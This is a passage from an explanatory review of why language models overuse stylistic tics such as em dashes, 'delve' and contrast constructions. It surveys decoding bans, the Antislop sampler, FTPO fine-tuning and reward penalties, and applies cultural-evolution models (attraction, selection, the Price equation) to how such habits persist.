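Software can also intervene between the model and its output. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. Some services let developers add a number to a token's logit, and according to OpenAI, adding −100 effectively bans the token. The model cannot override this, but one word can have several tokens. For example, "time" with a space before it and "time" without one are separate tokens, so a developer has to block both. The em dash is harder to block because many tokens join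 it to a neighbouring word, as in "—not" or "—from".

The model can also spell the same thing with other tokens. In *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked GPT-4o to say "Hello World" and banned the two tokens that make it up. The model wrote "hello, world!" instead. When the developer banned those tokens too, it produced "Hello World" from another set. Bans can also block unrelated words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" would also block "catatonic" and every other word that starts with that token.

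The Antislop sampler avoids this by waiting until a whole banned phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again. The new probability is

*p*new = *p*old · 10^(−10*s*),

where *s* is a setting between 0 (no ban) and 1 (in effect a complete ban). A filter removes candidates that are much less likely than the best remaining one, so that the replacement still makes sense.

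Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list and *s* is 0.2. At some point the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "mural", 0.0005. The sampler cuts "tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, and the filter in this example requires at least a tenth, so "tapestry" goes through. If the model's preference for "tapestry" had been weaker, another word would have replaced it. The method roughly tests whether a phrase is needed, because it lets the phrase through when the model has no good alternative, but it doesn't measure whether the phrase is useful to the reader.

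Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on Gemma 3 12B with lists of up to 8,000 phrases and patterns. At full strength it removed all of them, and the writing scored slightly better than before, while simple token bans cut the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100 with the longest list. The sampler can also handle patterns with gaps, and it removed every instance of "it's not X, it's Y" from a small Qwen model's output. The sampler slowed output by 69% with a list of 1,000 entries and by 96% with 8,000, although few users would need lists that long.

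The sampler also needs the model's probabilities for candidate tokens, which commercial services don't always provide. OpenAI tells developers to leave out the setting that returns them whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering, and Astra always does. Outside developers therefore can't use this sampler with Astra. They can still generate several answers and keep the one with the fewest tics, or ask for a rewrite. In a small Italian test by Boggia, keeping the best of six answers cut "not X, but Y" by about two thirds, and rewriting removed it entirely.

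### Fine-tuning against a list

To make the change last, Paech and colleagues turned the sampler's corrections into training data. Each example is an unfinished text that stops just before a banned phrase. They marked one possible next token as rejected, such as the start of "Elara", a name Gemma used about 85,000 times as often as people do. They marked several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", as preferred. Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), adjusts the model's scores at that one position.

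If *y*(*c*) is the score of an alternative and *y*(*r*) the score of the rejected token, the gap between them is Δ = *y*(*c*) − *y*(*r*). For each alternative, training reduces

softplus(*m* − Δ),

where softplus is a smooth version of "the larger of this number and zero". This widens the gap until it reaches a chosen margin *m*, at which point that alternative's weight in the calculation falls to zero and it stops pushing. Two further penalties limit the damage. One lets the scores of the rejected and preferred tokens move a certain distance before it applies, and the other holds the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

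The table compares FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same examples. GPT-5 scored writing quality, and vocabulary diversity is relative to the original model.

| Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality (0–100) | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
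| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Removing the patterns was easier than preserving quality. When Paech and colleagues left out the rule that stops the training at the margin, suppression rose to 98% but quality fell to about 20. The method also worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which started repeating itself under this kind of training, so they had to restrict the changes to the model's last layer. Suppression then reached only 66%.

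The suppression figures count only what is on the list, so they would miss any replacements. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that a larger Gemma that had already undergone this training avoided the listed names but overused new ones. When they also banned its 20 most common names, it overused "Fitzwilliam" instead. The tuned model varied the openings of its English sentences more, which suggests some benefit beyond names, but its most common Spanish opening persisted.

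In Boggia's experiments on "not X, but Y", the training method also mattered. DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain Italian texts taught a small Qwen model to rank the pairs correctly, but the model's own use of the construction rose from 6.0 to 6.9 per 1,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain texts cut the rate from 7.5 to 0.2. The second method stored its changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be applied at partial strength. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argumentative essays was about the same as in human ones. The tests were small, with about six prompts, and Boggia did not measure whether the adapter changed the meaning of the texts.

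An adapter or a fine-tuned copy is specific to one base model. When the developer releases a new base model, it won't have the correction unless someone repeats the training or reuses the corrected answers as training data.

### Filtering data and changing the reward

Developers can act earlier by removing examples of a habit before training. This requires knowing which examples matter, and a model's habits may not come from the most common material in its data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories and found at least one of 11 stock words, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse", in 88% of them. They then searched the post-training data of OLMo 3, a relative of one of the four models. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data, about 4%, contained any of the words.

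An audit of the most common themes in that data would have found fan fiction and adult content but missed the lighthouses. Once developers know which words to search for, they can easily delete the 3,053 stories. But Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without them, so nobody knows whether the lighthouses would disappear or another stock setting would replace them. Stylistic tics are harder to filter out than stories about Elias, because discarding every document with an em dash would remove a lot of good prose.

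Reinforcement learning offers a more direct remedy, which is to subtract points for each use of a tic. If *R* is the score from the reward model, *n* the number of times the tic appears and λ the size of the penalty, training then favours answers with a high value of

*R* − λ*n*.

The penalty leaves the reward model's preferences in place. If the reward model adds *b* points for each "not X, but Y", the construction still increases the total reward whenever *b* is larger than the penalty λ. A penalty large enough to outweigh the bonus applies equally to uses that are appropriate in context. The penalty also covers only the forms that the counter detects, so an answer with "rather than" or a double hyphen may avoid it. Removing the source of the bonus, as OpenAI did with creature words, avoids these problems, but developers must find the source first.

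The fall in em dashes between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 could have come from a penalty, edited examples or different instructions to raters. Counts of em dashes in the models' output can't show which.

### How a complaint reaches training

When a chatbot apologises for its dashes and promises to stop, the promise has no effect outside that conversation. A complaint affects the next model only if it changes the training data, the judgements that determine the reward, or the developers' priorities.

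Comparing answers in pairs is a poor way to register this kind of complaint. A person choosing between two answers sees a contrast construction once or twice, and may like it. The annoyance comes from seeing it in hundreds of answers, which no single comparison shows. When users objected to an overly complimentary version of ChatGPT, the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed, in remarks quoted by Fortune, that flattering answers win side-by-side tests but become too much when they are everywhere. If the same is true of tics, people's choices could keep rewarding a habit they complain about.

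Freeburg cites a post in which Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had adjusted the em dash rate in response to user preference. Elsewhere in the paper, Freeburg describes the adjustment as an increase. If that is right, user preferences helped create the habit users later wanted removed.

Staff can also respond to complaints directly. The changes in Opus 5.5 came soon enough after the complaints about Opus 5 that they could have been such a response, but Anthropic may have noticed the problem in its own tests long before.

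The creature words are the best-documented case, and there user complaints led to a fix only indirectly. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. It checked "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across them and asked to have them included. The rise in their use did not seem alarming at first. OpenAI found the cause only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, then removed the reward responsible and filtered the training data. The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training.

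## Attraction, selection and inertia: what each predicts

*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) uses Cinderella to explain a long dispute among researchers who study how culture changes. The tale has lasted for centuries, although hardly anyone retells it word for word. The reason may be selection, in which people keep choosing the tale over others and repeat it accurately enough for their choice to matter. Or it may be attraction, in which each narrator rebuilds the story from a rough memory, and narrators are alike enough to rebuild it in much the same way. Much of this dispute carries over to language models.

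### Attraction in human culture

The theory of attraction comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber. *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (Sperber, 1996) describes culture as long causal chains in which ideas lead people to produce public things, such as speech, which give other people ideas. Each step transforms what it passes on, and Sperber treats exact copying as the limiting case of zero transformation. The transformations tend towards certain forms, which he calls attractors. Near an attractor, they are small and cancel one another out, so the result looks like copying.

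*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. The standard spelling survives because a student taking notes knows the word and writes it correctly instead of copying the error.

Another of their examples is the Latin loanword "data", which English speakers can pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Suppose each use of either pronunciation leads to five later uses of the same one, so neither has an advantage in being copied. Suppose also that each "dar-ta" leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If "day-ta" starts at one use in a thousand, it makes up 86% of uses after 40 rounds. The whole change comes from people converting one form into the other.

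If em dashes persist by attraction, something in the way developers make models must turn other punctuation into dashes more often than it turns dashes into other punctuation. Claidière and colleagues treat attractors as statistical descriptions, so calling the dash an attractor would not explain why it persists. They look for the explanation in "factors of attraction", the specific causes that bias the transformations. The sound system of English is one such factor, and the pretraining text could be another in the case of a model's tic.

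Claidière and colleagues also count selection, in which a form is common mainly because it reproduces well, as a special case of attraction. By that definition, a tic that spread only because raters liked it would be an attractor too. Acerbi and Mesoudi call this the extended concept and prefer a narrow one, limited to transformation during transmission. Lewens also argues for a restricted meaning in *Cultural selection*. Below, "attraction" has the narrow meaning, because only that meaning makes attraction and selection alternative explanations of a lasting tic.

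Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that selection needs existing variation, while transformation can introduce a form that nobody has used before. Because preference learning works by selection, it can't promote a word that no rollout contains.

### Can selection matter when attractors are strong?

Sperber and others argued that strong attractors would swamp any effect of selection. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, started from strong attractors and reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, a number *x* between 0 and 1 represents each person's idea. A learner observes someone else's idea and shifts it towards 0 if it is below a threshold, or towards 1 if it is above. Sharecropping contracts in Illinois show a similar pattern, since nearly all of them either split the crop equally or give the landowner two-thirds. Henrich and Boyd then added weak selection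 by making learners slightly more likely to learn from people with a higher *x*.

They simulated 200 people whose ideas moved halfway to an attractor each round, with a selective advantage of only 5% for people at 1 over people at 0. Everyone soon ended up near 0 or 1. Attraction then had no further effect, because nobody could cross the threshold between the two. The slight preference for people at 1 was the only systematic force left, and it gradually moved the population to 1. At these settings the odds of the favoured form grow by 5% per round, so it takes about 50 rounds to go from 40% of the population to 90%. The stronger the attractors are, the more closely the population behaves as if people were copying discrete units.

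The same could happen with punctuation. Suppose training pushed each model firmly towards either dashes or commas, and no model switched. Attraction would have created the two options, but even a slight preference among raters could determine which one prevailed.

Claidière and Sperber (2007) replied in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* that this result depends on a deterministic view of attraction. In Sperber's original theory, an attractor only makes some transformations more probable, so an idea can also move away from it. When that can happen, attraction and selection both affect the final outcome.

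Acerbi and Mesoudi describe another of their objections, that Henrich and Boyd had selection favour an idea exactly at an attractor. If selection favoured a mixed idea instead, the population would settle at whichever attractor's range included that idea. Suppose raters liked a moderate number of dashes best, but models tended to use either very many or almost none. Training on the raters' choices could then produce a model that uses far more dashes than any rater wanted.

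Acerbi and Mesoudi find this reply intuitively more convincing, but they doubt that theoretical models alone can settle the dispute, since either side can choose assumptions that suit it. They know of only one experiment that explicitly compared the two forces. Eriksson and Coultas passed stories along chains of people. Some participants retold the stories from memory, while others chose which stories to read and pass on but could not change them. Disgusting details survived better than mild ones in both versions. The mild details disappeared completely when people could only choose, but some remained when people could only retell, which suggests that selection had the larger effect. Researchers could separate the forces in language models similarly, by training models on one another's unfiltered answers in one condition and only filtering a fixed set of answers in the other.

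### The Price equation

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Let *z* be 1 for an answer that contains a tic and 0 for one that doesn't, so that the average *z̄* is the share of answers with the tic. Let *ω* be the number of descendants an answer has, divided by the average number. Then

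Δ*z̄* = Cov(*ω*, *z*) + E(*ω* · Δ*z*).

The covariance term measures selection and is positive if answers with the tic have more descendants than answers without it. The other term measures change during transmission, which is the average difference between descendants and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of descendants. Attraction contributes to this term when the differences tend in one direction. If a tic persists by inertia alone, both terms are zero.

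The equation can divide up a change only after someone has decided which answers descend from which. Price's own example was a shopper choosing apples from a batch. Anyone can see which apples the shopper keeps and check separately whether those apples ripen or rot. Developers who filter rollouts for training can likewise record which answers they keep and then see how the next model's answers differ. But a new model's answer draws on a vast number of documents, none of which is clearly its parent.

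Lewens invents a case to show how badly this can go wrong. Many people see a mediocre gadget, think they can do better, and build the same improved version. It happens to match one that a shy inventor had already made without anyone noticing. If the mediocre gadget counts as the parent, the equation shows intense selection for the mediocre design, even though nobody wanted it.

The selection term can also include the effects of attraction. In another of Lewens's examples, talented bakers admire other talented bakers and work out the same technique without copying them. Their technique matches that of the bakers they admire, so the transmission term is zero and the equation attributes the whole change to selection. Similarly, if developers keep answers with a tic for training and the next model uses the tic, it may have learned it from those answers or might have used it anyway. To find out,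 developers would have to train a second model on similar answers without the tic.

### A worked example

The following model keeps the two possibilities apart. In each round, a language model writes many answers, developers keep some of them, and the next model learns from those. Let *p* be the share of answers with the tic and *s* the penalty on it. With *s* = 0.3, an answer with the tic is only 70% as likely to get through as one without it. The share among the answers that get through is

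*q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sp*).

Let *d* be the chance that the tic gets lost in transmission, and *a* the chance that the next model regenerates it from an answer that lacked it. The next share is

*p*′ = (1 − *d*)*q* + *a*(1 − *q*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *d*)*q*.

The second form shows that *a* is the share of answers that would contain the tic even if none of the training examples did. The factor 1 − *a* − *d* measures how much the examples matter.

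If *a* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.05, then without a penalty *p* settles at *a*/(*a* + *d*), or 0.67, from any starting point. A 30% penalty lowers it to about 0.29, where it stays for as long as the penalty lasts. The Price equation shows that it stops there because selection removes 6.7 percentage points in each round and regeneration puts the same amount back. A steady share can therefore result from two strong opposing forces. When the penalty ends, *p* rises back towards 0.67, covering 15% of the remaining distance in each round.

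A tic that never regenerates (*a* = 0) but is still lost 5% of the time can persist only if something rewards it. With a 30% advantage (*s* = −0.3), it settles at 0.78. If developers turn the advantage into a 30% penalty, the tic falls to zero.

For a tic that persists by inertia alone, *a* and *d* are both zero, and *p* stays at its current value. The table shows all three tics over ten rounds with a 30% penalty and ten more after the penalty ends. The rewarded tic appears twice because the result depends on whether its old advantage returns.

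| Tic | Share at the start | After 3 rounds of penalty | After 10 rounds of penalty | 10 rounds after the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerated (*a* = 0.10, *d* = 0.05) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded (*a* = 0, *d* = 0.05), advantage gone for good | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rewarded (*a* = 0, *d* = 0.05), advantage returns | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Inherited (*a* = 0, *d* = 0) | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

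After three rounds of a penalty, the tics look much alike. These early rounds show that the penalty worked, but not why the tic had lasted. The differences appear later, when the frequency of the regenerated tic stops falling, and especially after the penalty ends.

A rebound doesn't prove attraction, however, because the rewarded tic also recovers if the penalty had only offset a reward model's preference for it. A slow decline doesn't rule out selection either. If developers remove the advantage without adding a penalty, the rewarded tic loses 5% of its share per round and still has a share of 0.47 after ten rounds. For a while, it looks much like a tic that persists without any reward.

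The model also helps with the dispute between Henrich and Boyd and their critics. If *a* and *d* are both zero, as when attractors are so strong that nothing crosses between them, even a 5% penalty eventually eliminates the tic. With *a* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.05, the same penalty only lowers the tic's share from 0.67 to 0.60. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how often a language model regenerates a tic that its training examples lack, compared with how strongly training favours or penalises it.

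Inertia doesn't require accurate copying. Henrich and Boyd consider learners who, 20% of the time, misjudge which of two ideas another person holds. If each learner copies one person, the population soon drifts to an even mixture (in the notation above, *a* and *d* are both 0.2, and *p* settles at 0.5). But if each learner observes ten people and adopts whichever idea seems most common, the error for the population as a whole is at most about 2%, so the idea that is already common stays common.

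Language models could show something similar if they exaggerate whatever is most common in their training examples. If so, a penalty that cut a tic to well below half of the answers could remove it permanently, even after the penalty ended.

All of this treats *a* as fixed. In a real model, a penalty changes the weights and may also make the tic less likely to regenerate. But if the next release starts from a new base model, the penalty may have no effect on that release's *a*.

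### Linkage to a rewarded trait

A tic can spread because it often accompanies something that training rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers are warm in tone and half are plain, and a tic appears in 60% of the warm answers and 20% of the plain ones, or 40% overall. If raters are 30% more likely to favour a warm answer than a plain one and ignore the tic, it will appear in 42.6% of the answers they favour, even though it is no more common within either group than before.

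The selection term of the Price equation is positive here because answers with the tic did better, but the term doesn't measure why. Henrich and Boyd give a related example in which learners see how much game each hunter brings home and copy the successful hunters, including their beliefs about how long to pursue prey. Such a belief spreads in proportion to how much it contributes to the catch. A useless belief could also spread if successful hunters happened to hold it.

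If raters reward warmth and the tic merely accompanies it, removing the tic from a warm answer would not change their verdict. Editing answers can therefore distinguish this linkage from a direct reward for the tic. If linkage is the cause, developers could penalise the tic and keep the warmth, provided the model can produce warmth without the tic.

### Answers, training runs and releases

Suppose a reward model scores answers slightly higher when they contain a tic, over many rounds of a single training run. With the 30% advantage and 5% loss from the worked example, a tic that starts in 2% of answers appears in half of them after 20 rounds and in 78% after 40. A tic that starts in 10% of answers also reaches 78%. Within the run this is clearly selection, because answers with the tic score better and training makes them more likely.

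Now suppose the company starts every release from a new base model but keeps the same reward model. Someone who sees only the finished releases will find the tic in 78% of answers each time, regardless of how common it was at the start of training or whether the new model learned anything from the old one. The tic is regenerated in each release, so it recurs by attraction, and the biased reward model is the factor of attraction. Within each training run, the tic still spreads by selection among answers.

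Selection can also happen among models, even if no training run rewarded a tic. A company might train several candidate models, each of which regenerates its own tics, and release the one that test users like best.

Researchers who study human culture have the same problem. Acerbi and Mesoudi imagine that one person has ideas X, Y and Z, and a second person learns only X and Y from the first. If we count ideas, X and Y were copied faithfully and Z was selected against, but if we count people, the second person transformed what the first one knew. Acerbi and Mesoudi think no single unit is correct, and suggest choosing whichever suits the question.

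Which explanation fits also depends on how finely we describe the trait. Acerbi and Mesoudi suggest that attraction explains why stories about the undead are popular in general, while selection helps to explain why Dracula in particular did so well. Similarly, models might regenerate the habit of correcting a view nobody holds, while raters' preferences determine whether it takes the form "it's not X, it's Y" or "rather than X". Evidence that one wording is rewarded would not show that the broader habit depends on reward.

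Under one workable definition, a release *currently rewards* a tic if, during that release's own post-training, replacing the tic with a plain equivalent and changing nothing else would make training less likely to reinforce the answer, or make developers less likely to keep it as an example.

- **The release's own post-training.** If raters favoured a word two years ago and it survives only in old example answers, its persistence is inertia, even though selection put it there.
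- **Changing nothing else.** This separates a reward for the tic from a reward for something that accompanies it.
- **Post-training only.** If pretraining counted as a reward, every habit learned from human text would be a rewarded one and attraction would disappear by definition. For the same reason, imitating examples in supervised fine-tuning doesn't count as a reward, but choosing which examples to keep does.

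Researchers need to measure any added penalty separately from the preference it is meant to offset, because the two could cancel out and make the tic look unrewarded.

### What would distinguish the explanations

The predictions in the table below assume that only one explanation applies, that nothing else changes in the next releases, and that enough rounds pass for the differences to show. More than one explanation may apply to a real tic. For example, if a habit reappears at a low rate in every new model and raters' preferences make it common, removing the reward for it would lower the rate to a stable level above zero.

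The same tic appearing in unrelated models, which share no weights or model-written data, is strong evidence against inertia. It is weaker evidence for attraction, because developers who work separately may still use raters with similar tastes. A better test would be to train unrelated models without any current reward for the tic and see whether it still appeared. For a tic linked to another trait, "reward" in the table means the reward for that other trait, and the penalty applies to the tic itself.

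| What happens | Attraction | Selection | Inertia | Linkage to a rewarded trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers remove the reward | No change, since the tic did not depend on a reward | The tic declines, perhaps slowly | No change, since no current reward supported the tic | The tic declines if the rewarded trait does |
| Developers penalise the tic | It falls to a level above zero and stays there | It falls towards zero if the penalty outweighs the reward | It falls towards zero | It falls, and the rewarded trait can remain |
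| Developers lift the penalty | It climbs back to its old level | It returns only if the reward is still there and some answers still contain the tic | It stays where the penalty left it | It returns if the rewarded trait still tends to bring it along |
| Developers start from unrelated models | It appears wherever the same factors of attraction are present | It appears if training applies the same reward and the model sometimes produces the tic | It does not appear, except by coincidence | It appears if training rewards the same trait and the tic accompanies that trait in the new model too |

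## Pretraining text as a source

A tic is something models do more often than people. Goedecke (2025), in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, points out that nobody would have remarked on the em dash if models had used it at the human rate. Because a base model learns to continue text the way its corpus would, having read many examples of a tic doesn't by itself explain this overuse. Anyone who attributes a tic to pretraining has to find a part of the corpus where it is unusually common and explain why assistants write like that part.

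### Scanned books

Goedecke suggests that models picked up their em dash habit from old printed books. He observes that GPT-3.5 did not have the habit, that GPT-4o used roughly ten times as many em dashes, and that GPT-4.1 was worse still. He thinks the books in the training data changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In 2022 OpenAI probably used public web pages and pirated books, and the pirated books tended to be recent and popular. AI companies then wanted more good prose and began scanning printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. He expects the scanned books to be older on average, and he cites a study of punctuation in which dashes peaked in 1860 at about 0.35% of the word count, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades.

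These figures, 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words in 1860 and a little over 2.5 now, are too small to explain the change. A model trained only on average prose from 1860 that copied its punctuation perfectly would use a third as many dashes as GPT-4.1 did in Freeburg's essays. Some books contain far more. Goedecke gives a count of 1,728 em dashes for *Moby-Dick*, about eight per 1,000 words, but nobody has shown that companies scanned mostly books like that.

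The timing is also tight, because OpenAI announced GPT-4o only three months after Anthropic began scanning. Goedecke concedes that he may have the dates wrong, and that newly scanned books may not be older than pirated ones. He is puzzled that models would pick up only the punctuation of old novels, since the models' prose doesn't read like *Moby-Dick*.

Goedecke rejects explanations based on typography. Some people, for example, blame models' em dashes on the blogging site Medium, which automatically turns two hyphens into an em dash. He replies that this could explain why a model prints one character instead of another, but not why it interrupts its sentences so often.

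### Markdown

Freeburg traces the em dash to a different part of the corpus, the large amount of Markdown text on sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange. In Markdown, hyphens introduce list items and rows of them separate sections, so a model may learn that dashes divide a text into parts. If a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and bullets but can keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training then raises or lowers how often the model uses it. Freeburg considers this explanation compatible with the idea that raters like dashes, since raters can only favour something the model already produces.

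The step from hyphens to em dashes is the weak one. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash has no role in Markdown's syntax. The model would have to apply what it learned about hyphens at the start of a line to a different character in the middle of a sentence. Goedecke's objection to typographic explanations applies here too, because seeing a mark used one way should mainly teach a model to use it that way.

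Freeburg's main evidence is that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, when told to avoid Markdown, dropped their headings and bullets but kept most of their dashes. However, the models would also keep their dashes if dashes had nothing to do with Markdown, just as they keep commas.

The models whose dashes disappeared are better evidence for a link between Markdown and dashes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly stopped using dashes when told only to avoid Markdown. Across Freeburg's twelve models, those that used more Markdown also tended to use more dashes (correlation about 0.57). But post-training could have produced either pattern, for instance if a company's raters liked both Markdown and dashes.

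Freeburg admits that the account is hard to falsify, because it can explain both a model that uses many dashes (post-training amplified the Markdown habit) and one that uses none (post-training suppressed it). A better test would be to train a base model on text with very little Markdown, such as books or transcripts of speech. If the account is right, that model should use few dashes. With old books, the same test would separate this account from Goedecke's, which predicts many dashes. Freeburg also suggests counting how often dashes in training corpora fall at structural boundaries and how often inside sentences, which would at least show whether the corpora contain the pattern that models supposedly learn from them.

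### Four dashes from a base model

Freeburg ran the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same computer and had both write essays on ten topics. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the assistant produced none in 9,241.

Four dashes are too few to support a strong conclusion. If the two versions used dashes equally often, all four would appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time. In Freeburg's main experiment, the assistant wrote roughly 10,000 more words without a dash, also with no ban on Markdown. Including those words lowers the chance to under 1%. But dashes often come in pairs around an aside, and if these four were two pairs, the chance rises to about 9%. The base model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 1.25 dashes per 1,000 words.

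So the base model probably had a weak tendency to use dashes that post-training removed, though the count can't show whether that tendency came from Markdown, books or something else. Even 1.25 is well below the average of 3.23 in Freeburg's human essays, so pretraining did not produce overuse in this family. Comparing base models with assistants would be more useful in a family whose assistants use many dashes, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions of GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6.

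### The 21 words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, asked the same question about vocabulary. In 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, they found about 7,300 words whose frequency had changed significantly between 2020 and 2024. They then went through the words in order, starting with the largest increases and skipping any with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50.

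A word can spread for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so the researchers also tested which of the 50 words ChatGPT overuses. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one of the words were significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. These "focal words" include "delves", "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores".

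Juzek and Ward then looked for the cause. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so they used other collections as stand-ins. The table shows some of their counts per million words.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts | PubMed | arXiv abstracts | News and transcripts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
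| underscores | 60.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| realm | 10.7 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Juzek and Ward conclude that the training data probably isn't the cause. The case is strong for "delves", because none of the collections they used as stand-ins for that data comes near ChatGPT's rate. It is weaker for "realm", "surpasses", "surpassing" and "boasts", each of which is more common in at least one collection than in ChatGPT's abstracts. The real training data may also contain a kind of writing that none of these collections represents. They also checked national varieties of English, including Nigerian English, and found the focal words especially common in none of them. But most of those samples have only about a million words, so a rare word might appear once or not at all.

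Given the same summaries, GPT-4o mini used "delves" 23 times per million words, down from 183, and "underscores" 1,049 times, up from 60. Changes in the human writing available for training seem unlikely to have moved two such similar words so far in opposite directions.

To examine architecture and algorithms, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which share both. They measured per-word entropy, which they interpret as how surprising a text is to a model. The base model's entropy was almost the same for human abstracts (1.616) and ChatGPT's (1.633). The chat model's was 1.051 for human abstracts and 0.886 for ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to it. Juzek and Ward infer that architecture isn't the main cause and that fine-tuning or human feedback may be. However, the measure covers everything about the abstracts, not just the 21 words. The pattern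 is also weaker in newer models, since ChatGPT's abstracts were already slightly more predictable than human ones to the base version of Llama 3.1.

Finally, they tested whether people prefer the focal words. They recruited 201 participants in India, to approximate the workers who rate answers for AI companies, and showed them pairs of abstracts for the same paper. In the pairs used for this test, one abstract had at least three focal words and the other had none. The 607 ratings of these pairs left after exclusions showed no significant preference for either version.

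Juzek and Ward separately analysed the many abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence. For these, participants chose the version without the focal words about 58% of the time, a significant difference. For the other pairs, they slightly preferred the version with the focal words, but the difference was well within chance. By 2024 "delve" was notorious, and the participants may have recognised it as a sign of AI, which raters a few years earlier could not have done. Juzek and Ward also note that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words probably made some abstracts worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what earlier raters liked. In their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they found that Llama's assistant version used almost all the known overused words more often than its base version did.

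### Base models and their assistants

Base models are also closer to human writing on broader measures of style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of each of 500 British texts from many genres and compared the models' continuations with the original text that followed. They scored the texts on six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 grammatical features. One dimension runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing.

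The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest overall to the human originals. Its continuations differed from them about as much as the second part of a human text differs from the first. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did well. Most assistants drifted in the same directions, towards denser information and more explicit reference. Milička and colleagues call such shared tendencies "stylistic attractors", a term that doesn't imply any particular cause.

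The comparison isn't quite even, because the assistants needed an instruction to continue the text and the base models didn't. Instructions can change a model's style a lot. When GPT-3.5 received ChatGPT's long system prompt, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own with a short prompt.

The same linguists report in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) that the phrase "a testament to the" never occurs in their human texts, about a million words, but occurs 163 times per million words in the models' English continuations. The phrase is rare or absent in the base models and common in assistants from several companies. The linguists suspect it spread through training on other models' output.

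Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and the assistants trained from them continue the same human openings, and kept only continuations of similar length. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts as AI-written, but only 9.2% of the base models'. Detectors presumably learn mostly from assistants' prose, so this could just mean that base models don't sound like assistants. Anand and colleagues also measured how closely each text matches existing writing. For each word in a text, they found the longest passage starting at that word that appears verbatim in a large collection from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. Human texts scored highest, base models' texts next and assistants' texts lowest in all five genres they tried.

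They then took the average difference in internal activity between the two versions and removed it from the assistants' activity as they wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in eight of the eleven assistants, so the assistants had evidently kept the ability to write less like assistants.

### Tracing habits in open corpora

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training doesn't cause the style. The paper compares 24 features in the output of 13 models with samples from two open corpora, the Pile and Dolma. It also makes four comparisons between a base model and its assistant version, none of which shows a statistically significant change in average overuse. But the test had little chance of detecting one. In the small OLMo model, average overuse rose from 8 times the corpus rate to 105 times, largely because the assistant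 put headings in nearly every answer, yet this increase wasn't statistically significant.

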